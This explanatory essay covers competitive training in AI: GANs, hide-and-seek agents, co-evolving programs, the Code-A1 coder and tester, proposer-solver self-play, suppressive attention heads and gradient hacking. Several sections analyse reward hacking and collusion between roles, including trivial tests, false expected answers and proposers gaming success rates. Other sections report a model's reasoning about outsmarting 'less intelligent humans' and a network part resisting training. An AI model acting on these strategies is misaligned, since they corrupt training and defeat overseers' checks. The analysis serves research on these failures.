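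R3GAN also beat StyleGAN2, the older system Huang and colleagues started from, on photographs of faces. R3GAN scored 2.75 and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78 on a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better. Little of this gain came directly from the new objective. In shorter training runs, removing StyleGAN2's special features raised its score from 7.52 to 12.46. The new objective then reduced the score to 11.65, and newer network designs reduced it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues say that stable training allowed them to adopt those designs.

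R3GAN scored slightly better than EDM, a leading diffusion model, on small images from 1,000 categories (2.09 against 2.23). It needed one pass through the network per image, while EDM needed 79. Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger images from those categories or on generating images from text. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used it to generate embryo images, partly because of its stability. The old claim that GANs are inherently too unstable to train no longer holds at these scales.

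### Hide-and-seek

A discriminator can only judge images, but opponents that can move objects around have many more ways to respond to each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps, with one to three hiders against one to three seekers. At every moment, each hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

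Any agent could grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The agents were not directly rewarded for using objects, but they went through six strategies, most of which created the problem that the next one solved.

| Strategy | Team that learned it | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Locking boxes together to make a fort | Hiders | About 25 million |
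| Using a ramp to climb into the fort | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | About 110 million |
| Riding a box to the fort | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking every box before building the fort | Hiders | After 380 million |

Baker and colleagues expected the race to end when the hiders locked the ramps. But the seekers learned to move a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box and "surf" the box across the arena. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground, and a box moved with any agent holding it.

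Surfing relied on a flaw in the simulator, just as Eurisko's fleets relied on loopholes in a war game. The agents found other flaws too. Some hiders fled the arena behind a shield of boxes, despite a 10-point penalty for leaving. Competition makes such discoveries more likely, because a team that is losing under the intended rules can gain a lot from a loophole. The designers set up the competition to produce useful skills, but it rewarded any strategy that won.

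The sequence also depended on the set-up. Fewer of the strategies appeared when the arenas varied less, and training runs that learned from much smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth strategy. In the main experiments, a single network controlled every agent on both teams, but agents with separate networks went through the same six strategies, though they needed more games.

The reward was a poor measure of what the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock every box, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues therefore tested the agents on five new tasks and compared them with untrained agents and with agents previously rewarded for exploring unfamiliar situations.

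The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, discovering the order in which to lock four boxes, and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the explorers at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind each side of a wall. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as untrained agents but learned slightly more slowly. This was the most surprising result, because they had built forts throughout their training.

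Baker and colleagues think the fort-building skill was too entangled with the rest of the game to be reused. They suggest that the agents carried over ways of perceiving and representing a scene rather than skills. In a further analysis, the agents improved on the memory and navigation tasks as the arms race went on, but their performance on the building tasks showed no relation to its progress. Someone who watched only the games would have overestimated how much general skill the agents gained from the race.

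### Winning without improving

In a contest, a constant score may mean that both sides are improving equally fast or that neither is improving at all. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named this effect after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, distinguish three kinds of progress. A component makes *local progress* if it gets better against its current opponents, *historical progress* if it gets better against earlier ones, and *global progress* if it gets better against all possible ones.

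They studied simulated predator and prey robots whose controllers evolve by mutation and selection. Earlier experiments of this type most often produced a cycle. Suppose prey can escape to the left or right and predators can guard one side. When the prey go left, predators that guard the left spread. Prey that go right then do better, so predators switch to the right, and going left becomes the best escape again. Each change helps the population that makes it, but after four changes both populations are back where they started. This is the θψ game with two possible values for each player.

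Such a cycle is possible because the contest is *intransitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every option loses to another. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, shows that no single ranking can then represent which option beats which. Which of two competitors ranks higher may depend on the opponents they face, so a test against only a few opponents can misjudge their strength.

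Testing each generation's best predators against earlier prey reveals the cycle. Predators that guard the left catch all the past prey that went left and none that went right, so they beat about half of their past opponents however long evolution continues. Predators making historical progress would beat nearly all of them. The same test reveals forgetting, in which a component loses to an opponent that its ancestors could beat. Simione and Nolfi also describe a *master tournament*, which adds opponents from later generations and so gives some evidence of global progress.

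An arms race can also stop because one side wins. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win a game and so never receive a useful reward. A generator loses its training signal in the same way when its discriminator is too good. Opponents that learn together avoid this problem as long as their abilities stay close.

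An obvious remedy for cycling is to keep the best individuals of each generation in a "hall of fame" and train against all of them. This produces historical progress, meaning improvement against past opponents, but may not improve performance against others. In a 1998 experiment, robots trained this way became better at beating the archived opponents but were less effective overall than robots trained without an archive. Simione and Nolfi attribute this partly to overfitting to the particular opponents in the archive.

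Simione and Nolfi's method keeps some opponents out of training. Each population has 80 robots. Ten evolve for a while against ten varied opponents, and the ten new robots and the original 80 then face all 80 opponents. The best 80 of the 90 survive, which removes robots that improved against the ten training opponents by getting worse against the rest. Simione and Nolfi report that this produced the first long-term global progress in experiments with predator and prey robots. The robots' behaviour also became more complex over the generations, although performance sometimes improved without added complexity.

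Even without cycles, a race may run out of new strategies. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that when two players have exactly opposed rewards, only a small intransitive set of strategies remains useful as the players improve, so they stop encountering anything new. Baker and colleagues likewise doubted that hide-and-seek in its original form would produce strategies beyond the six.

### Programs that compete with their predecessors

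Language models can now rewrite whole programs, where older methods made random changes, but evolving these programs in competition raises the same questions. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved strategies for a maritime capture-the-flag game with three boats on each side. Their system, FAMOU, starts from four human-written strategies and uses a language model to improve the best programs found so far. It adds each new champion to the pool of opponents. It then doubles the weight of the opponent the champion does worst against, so that later programs gain most by doing better against that opponent.

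Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which improved the same starting programs against a fixed pool of opponents. The final test used five opponents from the original pool and five not used in training. The win rates below are for the better of two language models. Those for FAMOU and OpenEvolve against familiar opponents were calculated from their overall averages.

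| System | Familiar opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

ShinkaEvolve would have looked like the best system if tested only against familiar opponents, but FAMOU did better against new ones. With the other language model, only FAMOU kept its lead.

These results don't show how much the growing pool contributed. All three systems had the same number of rounds, but FAMOU used more computing in each one and checked its champions over 20 games per opponent. Scores from three games had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games, so choosing champions by three-game scores would mostly reward luck, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Li and colleagues removed each part of FAMOU in turn, and performance fell every time, but they ran each test only once. Better evidence that the strategies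 generalise comes from an outside competition, where FAMOU's program won the round with physical boats and came third in simulation.

Their success with an archive may seem to conflict with the older hall-of-fame result. The results may differ because FAMOU began with varied strategies written by people and kept shifting weight to the hardest opponent, whereas an archive that grows from a single line of robots may contain many similar opponents.

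In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs called warriors sabotage one another in the shared memory of a simulated computer. A warrior wins by making the others crash and being the last one running. Because instructions and data occupy the same memory, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code or its own. In each round, the language model evolves a new warrior against all the previous ones.

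Kumar and colleagues found that the warriors became generally robust, which would not happen if the population were only cycling through the same strategies. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, which fits the argument of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues that fewer strategies remain useful as skill rises. The arms race therefore produced real progress, but the results don't show that it could keep producing new strategies indefinitely.

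The rules of Core War and capture-the-flag decide who wins, and neither side can change them. An opponent that writes the tests has more room to manipulate the result. Code-A1, for example, trains a model that writes code against one that writes tests for that code.

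## A code writer and a test writer trained against each other

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write programs needs a reward for each program. The usual reward is the fraction of *unit tests* that the program passes. A unit test runs one function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer, for example by checking that add(2, 3) returns 5. The pass rate is a proxy for the global objective, which is a program that does what the question asks.

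A function that always returns 5 would pass that test. More tests would expose it, but good tests take a lot of work to write. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out that even carefully prepared benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question. A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative as the model improves, because it may miss the mistakes the model still makes. One remedy is to train a model to write new tests.

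### One model in both roles

Suppose a single model writes both the code and the tests. As the coder, it earns the fraction of tests that its program passes. As the tester, it earns half the fraction that the program fails, plus half the fraction of its tests that are valid, meaning that they run and give the right expected answer. If all the tests are valid and the program passes 40% of them, the coder earns 0.4 and the tester 0.8, for a total of 1.2. If the tests are valid but so easy that the program passes them all, the coder earns 1 and the tester 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The model therefore earns more by writing tests that are too easy to expose any faults in its program.

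This is collusion between two roles of the same model. Wang and colleagues argue that it becomes a danger when the model can see the program while writing the tests (*white-box* testing), because it can then choose inputs that the program handles correctly. Hiding the program (*black-box* testing) prevents this, but the tests become generic and miss mistakes specific to one program.

If training scores each role separately, the tester gets no credit for the coder's success, so the total exaggerates the incentive. Wang and colleagues used the black-box version in their self-play comparison, so their experiments don't show how far a white-box model would drift towards trivial tests.

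Another way to block this collusion is to reward the coder only for passing tests that the model did not write. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this in a system called CURE, where one model writes both programs and tests. A test loses a point for every wrong program that passes it.

### Two models with opposed rewards

Code-A1 gives the two jobs to separate models, so the tester can see the program without sharing in its success. For each question, a training step works as follows:

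1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. The tester reads the question and one of the programs, then writes eight sets of five tests aimed at that program. It does the same for the other seven.
3. The training procedure runs each test's input through a *reference solution*, a program supplied with the question that the procedure treats as correct. If the tester predicted the wrong answer, the procedure substitutes the reference solution's answer. It discards tests that crash or repeat another test in the set.
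4. The procedure runs each program on the remaining tests, and on old tests from a store called the *Mistake Book*.

For each question, the Mistake Book holds tests that earlier programs failed. A test's count rises when a program fails it and falls when a program passes it, and the procedure removes the test when its count reaches zero. The Mistake Book resembles the hall of fame used with competing robots, but it keeps successful tests instead of successful opponents and drops those that no longer catch mistakes.

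Let P_old be the program's pass rate on old tests and P_new its pass rate on new ones. The coder's reward is

½(P_old + P_new).

Let V be the fraction of new tests that were valid as the tester wrote them. The tester's reward is

αV + (1 − α) × ½(P_old − P_new + 1),

where α sets the weight on validity. If there are no old tests yet, the coder earns P_new and the second part of the tester's reward becomes (1 − α)(1 − P_new).

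Suppose a program passes 60% of the old tests and 40% of the new ones, and 80% of the new tests are valid. With α = 0.5, the coder's reward is ½(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.5. The tester's reward is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for validity plus 0.5 × ½(0.6 − 0.4 + 1) = 0.3 for difficulty, a total of 0.7.

If the tester switched to trivial tests that were all valid and that the program always passed, the coder's reward would rise to 0.8 and the tester's would fall to 0.65. Their combined reward would rise from 1.2 to 1.45. The tester's loss of 0.05 is small and depends on α. In this example, the tester would get a higher reward from trivial tests once α exceeded 0.6.

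### The reference solution

A tester that earns points when programs fail can write tests with wrong expected answers, which is easier than finding bugs. Suppose the coder's addition function is correct, there are no old tests, and the tester writes tests such as one that expects add(2, 2) to return 5. If nothing checked the expected answers, these tests would count as valid and the program would fail them all, so the tester would earn 1 point. Correct tests would earn it only 0.5, because the program would pass them.

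The reference solution reverses this. It returns 4, so the procedure corrects the test and the program passes. The tester earns nothing for validity or for difficulty. Neither model can alter the reference solution, so it provides an independent check on both, much as Lenat's protected code did in Eurisko.

Without a referee, correct programs could receive the lowest scores. The coder would either learn nothing or learn to reproduce the tester's false answers. The Mistake Book would make this worse, because a correct program could never remove the false tests from it by passing them.

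Wang and colleagues list the need for reference solutions as a limitation, and suggest that agreement among several programs might replace them. But programs written by the same model may share a mistake, and a vote would then count the right answer as wrong.

The reference solution also determines details that the question leaves open. One of Code-A1's questions is to find every set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The question doesn't specify the order of the sets, but the tests compare the whole output with the reference solution's. A correct program that used a different order would fail, so the tester could gain by choosing inputs with several answers, even if it found no bug.

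### Small gains over fixed tests

Wang and colleagues trained Code-A1 for 111 steps on 9,688 difficult questions about single Python functions. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained the same models on fixed "golden" tests, which they describe as human-annotated, and by black-box self-play.

In the table, the code score is the average percentage of correct programs across three benchmarks. The test score is the percentage of valid tests multiplied by the percentage of planted bugs that the tests detect.

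| | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code score: before training | 51.21 | 60.84 | 68.35 |
| Code score: golden tests | 56.23 | 65.14 | 70.37 |
| Code score: self-play | 55.88 | 64.67 | 70.39 |
| Code score: Code-A1 | 56.95 | 66.15 | 70.72 |
| Test score: before training | 3.63 | 8.91 | 14.72 |
| Test score: self-play | 6.76 | 15.09 | 19.52 |
| Test score: Code-A1 | 7.14 | 15.29 | 19.74 |

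Code-A1 has the highest score in every comparison, but its lead over golden tests is only 0.35 to 1.01 points, and its test scores exceed those of self-play by less than 0.4 points. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, so some of these differences may be luck. The results are stronger evidence that Code-A1 can match fixed tests than that it beats them.

With five tests, the self-play models detected more of the planted bugs than Code-A1 at every model size, for example 55.57% against 53.14% for the largest. Code-A1 had higher test scores because more of its tests were valid, although its design was meant to improve bug-finding.

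Some evidence suggests that the tester learned to aim at particular mistakes. On the three-numbers question, one program passed the golden tests and the tester's early tests even though it could return the same set of numbers twice. After training, the tester wrote inputs with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug.

Removing parts of the system from the smallest model gave these results:

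| Version | Code score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Full Code-A1 | 56.95 | 7.14 |
| Tester can't see the program | 55.00 | 5.59 |
| No Mistake Book | 55.78 | 6.99 |
| Tester doesn't predict answers | 56.59 | 2.43 |

Hiding the program from the tester hurt the coder most, which is the best evidence for white-box testing. Removing the Mistake Book also hurt the coder but barely affected the tester, and the reward formula helps explain why. Training compares each set of tests with the other seven for the same program. P_old, the term for old tests, is identical for all eight sets, so it cancels out and doesn't help the tester learn which new set is better.

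When α was 0, the tester had no incentive to predict correct answers. Its training became unstable and its test score fell to 3.94, even though the reference solution was still correcting its mistakes. When α was 1, the tester settled on trivial tests.

The contest may have been useful mainly for producing good tests, since a new coder did almost as well without a live opponent. When Wang and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of the trained tester's tests, its code score was 56.75, only 0.2 points below full Code-A1.

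Wang and colleagues also report that their 3-billion-parameter coder beat CURE's 7-billion-parameter model, by 66.15 to 64.33. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because Code-A1 started from models specialised for programming. The largest of these scored 68.35 before Code-A1 training, already above the 68.05 of CURE's trained 14-billion-parameter model.

### Models that set their own problems

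Code-A1 takes its questions from a dataset, but in *proposer-and-solver* training a model also invents the problems. The proposer would do best with impossible problems if it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, and with trivial ones if it were rewarded whenever the solver succeeded. Designers therefore reward it for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. Depending on the type of problem, the solver predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or reconstructs the program from examples. Python checks the solver's answers, so the proposer can't make a wrong answer count as right.

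Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, used a similar method for software repair. One model puts a bug into a real software project and then, as the solver, tries to fix it. Before the solver sees the bug, automatic checks confirm that tests which passed on the original code now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the failure. The procedure restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver might otherwise find the original code.

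*R-Zero* (2025) trains a challenger and a solver in turn without such a referee, and treats the solver's most common answer to a question as correct. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the challenger's reward as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the fraction of the solver's answers that agree with the most common one. A further penalty discourages near-duplicate questions.

The table shows the proposer's reward in each system. The first column is the fraction of answers that agree for R-Zero, and the fraction of attempts that succeed for the other two systems.

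| Fraction | Absolute Zero | Software repair | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | Not possible |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Absolute Zero and the software-repair system reward the proposer most for problems that the solver rarely solves, but proposing the very hardest ones is risky. If the solver succeeds 1% of the time, all eight of its attempts will fail in about 92% of cases, and the problem will look impossible. At a success rate of 20%, all eight fail only about 17% of the time. Wei and colleagues calculate that their proposer does best at a success rate of about 20%.

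Both systems improved their models. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on programming and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on questions prepared by people. Wei and colleagues' model gained 10.4 points on one benchmark of real software problems and 7.8 on a harder one, and it stayed ahead of a version trained on problems prepared by people.

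The rewards for difficulty contributed little to this. Zhao and colleagues' model scored 46.8 when they trained both roles and 45.4 when they trained only the solver. Wei and colleagues got nearly the same results when they rewarded the proposer for any bug that passed the checks, regardless of difficulty. They suggest that a single success rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn what makes a bug hard.

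### Answers by majority vote

R-Zero trains its solver on the solver's own most common answers, with no outside check on whether they are right. Three rounds of training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points. But the most common answer was right for only 63% of the questions in the third round, down from 79% in the first, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling: Tencent's R-Zero shows how LLMs can train themselves*. One of R-Zero's developers told VentureBeat that this was a fundamental problem for the approach.

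The challenger's reward helps explain the decline. It is highest when only half of the solver's answers agree, and the most common answer is then less likely to be right. An ambiguous question can divide the answers as well as a difficult one. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the related criticism that the reward measures how confused the solver is rather than whether a problem would teach it to use tools.

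Several later systems add other sources of judgement. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards questions on which several solvers disagree, though solvers with similar training may make the same mistakes. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the challenger human-written examples. *Socratic-Zero* (2025) uses a fixed teacher model, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge. A fixed teacher can be wrong, but training the other models can't change it. A judge that learns alongside the other models is another component whose reward needs checking.

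### Problems that teach nothing

A referee can confirm that an answer is correct without showing that the problem is worth solving. When Wei and colleagues told their model only to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. These bugs passed the checks but taught the solver little. Training worked better when they told the model to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. *SWE-growth* (2026), a newer system for software repair, trains its bug-writing model on examples built from real, resolved issues before self-play begins.

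Wei and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently capable proposer could earn the highest possible reward while the solver learned nothing. If the proposer's reward is highest when 20% of repairs succeed, it could write a test that ignores the code and passes at random 20% of the time. If the rules forbid random tests, it could calculate a number from the text of the repaired code and use that number to decide the result. The same repair would then always get the same result, but different repairs would still pass or fail as if by chance.

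Absolute Zero rejects random programs by running each one twice and comparing the outputs. This check is weak because a program that gives a different output one time in ten would pass 82% of the time. Even a perfect check on the tests would not be enough for software repair, because the proposer could put the unpredictable failure in the project itself and scramble the rest of the code to hide it. Wei and colleagues present these strategies as theoretical possibilities and doubt that a model unaware of how its training works would find them.

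A proposer could also get stuck on one type of problem without any trick. If long multiplication is difficult for the solver, the proposer can keep adding digits as the solver improves. This keeps the solver's success rate at the level where the proposer's reward is highest, and the solver practises only multiplication. Code-A1's tester is less able to do this, because the questions come from a dataset and the tester chooses only the inputs.

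Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the proposer well short of its best strategy, whereas GAN designers want the contest between their networks to settle at an equilibrium. They advise basing the problems on large, varied collections of real code and not letting training move the proposer far from its original instructions.

Zhao and colleagues found a different kind of warning sign when they trained a Llama model with Absolute Zero. Its written reasoning on one problem included an aim to "outsmart" groups of machines and "less intelligent humans". They observed several such worrying passages, but these don't show that the two roles were colluding or that the model acted on that aim. Python checked only the programs and answers, so the reward did not discourage this reasoning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address how to manage a system of self-improving components safely.

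## Attention heads that lower the probability of the right answer

Code-A1's two models work against each other because they have different rewards. Most neural networks, however, have a single loss, which measures their errors. For each word of a text, a language model's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word before seeing it. Can parts of a network work against each other when they all share one loss?

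Researchers have found parts of language models that regularly lower the probability of the right answer, although the way training assigns credit seems to rule this out. Training adjusts a network's weights, which are numbers. For each weight, it calculates the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone changed slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope works like a difference reward for a very small change, so training never favours a part for making the whole network worse. This is a potential game, with the loss as the function that all the weights share.

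### A head that suppresses copying

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 *attention heads*. An attention head takes information from earlier words and adds it to the model's calculation of the next word. That calculation gives every possible next word a score, called a *logit*, which the model converts into a probability. Adding 1 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

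The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". On sentences like this, some heads in GPT-2 Small copy the right name and raise its logit, while others, known as *negative heads*, lower it.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what one negative head does across ordinary text. They studied L10H7, which is head 7 in layer 10. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

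1. Earlier parts of the model predict that the next word will be "love", which is already in the phrase.
2. L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other words more likely, including the correct "war".

L10H7 lowers the probability of the right answer in the sentence about Mary because the copied name happens to be correct there. The reduction is too small to change the model's first choice.

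McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's role. They first replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average over many texts, and measured how far the model's probabilities moved. Their measure was *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They then restored only the copy-suppressing part of the head. This was its response to the 5% of earlier words that the model most expected to come next, and only so far as it lowered those words' own logits. The share explained is

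1 − (divergence with only copy suppression) / (divergence with the head's contribution removed).

If removing the contribution moved the probabilities by 0.1 and restoring copy suppression reduced this to 0.023, for example, the share would be 77%.

The estimate depends on the measure. When McDougall and colleagues used the size of the change in loss on each word instead, copy suppression explained only 45%. L10H7 scored higher than any other head they tested, but parts of the same procedure also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, so a high score is weak evidence by itself. The 5% of predictions that the head affected most are more convincing evidence. They accounted for half of its reduction in loss, and 80% of a sample of them fitted all three steps.

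### Why lowering the right answer can help

L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as better, but it lowers the model's average loss. This is possible because confident mistakes add heavily to the loss. Suppose a copied word is right 60% of the time, and the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and gives the remaining 0.1 to the word that is right the other 40% of the time. The table shows the loss in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, before and after a head cuts the copied word's probability to 0.6.

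| | Copied word at 0.9 | Copied word at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Copied word is right (60% of cases) | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Other word is right (40% of cases) | 2.30 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The head makes the model's prediction worse in most cases, but it lowers the average loss by almost a third. Someone who tested it only on sentences where copying gives the right answer would conclude that it damages the model.

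A model is *calibrated* if the words it gives a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time. McDougall and colleagues' evidence on how L10H7 affects calibration is unclear. They report that the head reduces GPT-2 Small's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. But they also report that removing the head's direct effect moved the model from overconfidence to underconfidence, which would mean that the head had been making the model more confident.

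McDougall and colleagues warn that even if L10H7 improves calibration, this may be a side effect. The head may instead have formed to undo crude copying by earlier layers.

Whole layers can also lower the probability of the right answer. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is". In versions of GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2, the last layer lowered the probability of the right city by shifting the prediction towards common words. Undoing this in GPT-2 Small raised the average probability of the right answer from 5.53% to 25.93%. Lv and colleagues interpret the last layer's effect as a guard against overconfidence. Every prompt had a capital city as its expected answer, so their test can't measure how much this effect helps in ordinary text, where "The capital of France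 is" might continue with "a" or "not".

L10H7 resembles a saboteur in that it reduces the effect of other heads, but training reinforces it for doing so only because this lowers the loss of the whole network. If the head made the model's predictions worse on average, training would weaken it. A *wtf* gene, by contrast, spreads by killing spores even though the yeast leaves fewer descendants.

Suppression also makes it harder to work out how much each head contributes. Suppose a copying head adds 3 to a word's logit and a negative head responds by subtracting 1. Removing the copying head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy names, later heads made up for part of the loss, and the two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation. Removing heads one at a time would therefore underestimate how much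 the copying heads contribute.

### Copying comes before suppression

If negative heads form to correct copying, they should appear in training at the same time as copying or after it. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested a related case in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and measured how often a model preferred the right name, "Mary", to the repeated name, "John". The head they followed lowers the probability of the repeated name, so it helps the model answer correctly.

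A Pythia model with 160 million parameters began near 50%, fell to 32% after 2,000 training steps and later rose close to 100%. Nine other training runs of the same size also fell below 50%. Someone monitoring only the model's overall loss on ordinary text would have missed the decline, because that loss kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the wrong answers partly to heads that copied the repeated name. At step 2,000, the logit of "Mary" was on average 0.75 below that of "John". Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name raised the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 0.80, just enough to put "Mary" ahead. When the researchers changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, which is good evidence that they were copying.

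At step 2,000, the head that later suppressed the repeated name was almost inactive, giving less than 1% of its attention to the second "John". A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. When the researchers put the fully trained version of this head into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged, the model chose the right name 69% of the time. The transplant closed 35% of the gap in logits between the early and final models. It closed 68% of the gap in a model with 410 million parameters and 41% in one with 1 billion.

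The order resembles the start of an arms race, with copying followed by suppression. Dahiya and Blondin don't know what causes this order. Suppression may become useful only when there is copying to suppress, or the model may happen to learn copying first from its training data. Their experiments don't show the copying heads becoming stronger in response, as a driver gene might after a suppressor spreads.

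### Competition for capacity

Parts of a network can also compete without undoing each other's work. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained small networks on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 = 11. The networks learned to represent the numbers as points on circles. With p numbers, the circle of frequency k places the number t at the angle

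2πkt / p.

At k = 1, the numbers run round the circle in order. At k = 2, each number is two places further round than the one before.

With 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles, and a network's random starting weights contain a faint version of each. Only three to five usually survive training. Circles that start stronger are more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between starting strength and survival rate. More circles survive when the network can use more numbers to represent each hour.

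The competition depends on *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a circle disappears unless the slope of the loss keeps rebuilding it. Once a few circles have removed most of the error, there is probably too little left to sustain the others, and they disappear even if no other circle reduces their output. Without weight decay, all the circles survived, but the network failed to generalise to new sums.

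Ding and colleagues compared this to the *Lotka–Volterra equations*, which ecologists use for predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators,

dx/dt = αx − βxy, and dy/dt = δxy − γy.

The terms containing xy represent predators eating prey. When Ding and colleagues fitted equations of this kind to the strengths of the circles, the predicted paths quickly became unstable. They got a better description by dropping the terms that multiply two strengths together:

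dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ αᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ,

where xᵢ is the strength of circle i. A negative αᵢⱼ means that circle i tends to grow more slowly, or shrink faster, when circle j is strong. This describes how the strengths change together but doesn't show that one circle causes another to shrink.

Some pairs of circles had positive coefficients. The network couldn't solve the task with one circle, still had a high loss with two, and had a loss near zero with three. The surviving circles therefore competed for capacity but also contributed to the same calculation. A head start helps to decide which circles survive, but that matters little here because they are all about equally useful. In a task where some solutions are better than others, a head start could leave the network with a worse one.

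### Whether part of a network could resist training

Training removes a circuit that contributes too little. Hubinger (2019) argues in *Gradient hacking* that a more capable part of a network, a mesa-optimiser, might stop training from changing it if its objective differed from the one the designers intended. It could check whether its objective had changed and make the whole network fail badly if it had. Any small change to the objective would then raise the loss, so training would leave the objective alone. As long as the check never caused a failure, there would be no training pressure to remove it either.

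A small model shows when this works. Let θ stand for the objective, which starts at 0 and which training would otherwise move to 1. Let c be the strength of the check, and suppose the loss is

(1 − θ)² + c|θ|.

When θ is 0, raising it slightly changes the loss at a rate of c − 2. With c = 3, the loss rises, so training keeps θ at 0. The slope of the loss with respect to c is |θ|, which is 0, so training doesn't weaken the check.

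The protection depends on θ staying exactly at 0. Training takes steps of limited size and estimates each slope from a small sample, so θ will often be slightly off. The slope with respect to c is |θ|, so at θ = 0.1 it is 0.1, and training weakens the check. Training never strengthens the check again, because |θ| can't be negative. Once c falls below 2, θ starts moving towards 1. Weight decay would speed this up by shrinking c even while θ was 0.

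The general argument against gradient hacking is that training calculates a gradient for every weight involved. If a check that protects an objective raises the loss, training can change the objective, the check, and the connections that carry the check's effect to the output. The possibility of a later failure doesn't prevent a training step, because each step follows only the current gradient. If a step sets off the failure, later steps can remove whatever caused it.

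A commenter on Hubinger's post proposed a way round this with two alarms, either of which could make the network fail. Let a and b be the strengths of the alarms, from 0 to 1, and let the size of the failure be

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

The slope with respect to a is 1 − b. If both alarms are fully on, the slope is 0, so weakening either alarm alone doesn't reduce the failure and training leaves both in place. But even at 0.99, each alarm has a slope of 0.01, so training slowly weakens them both. At 0.9, the slope is 0.1 and they weaken ten times as fast.

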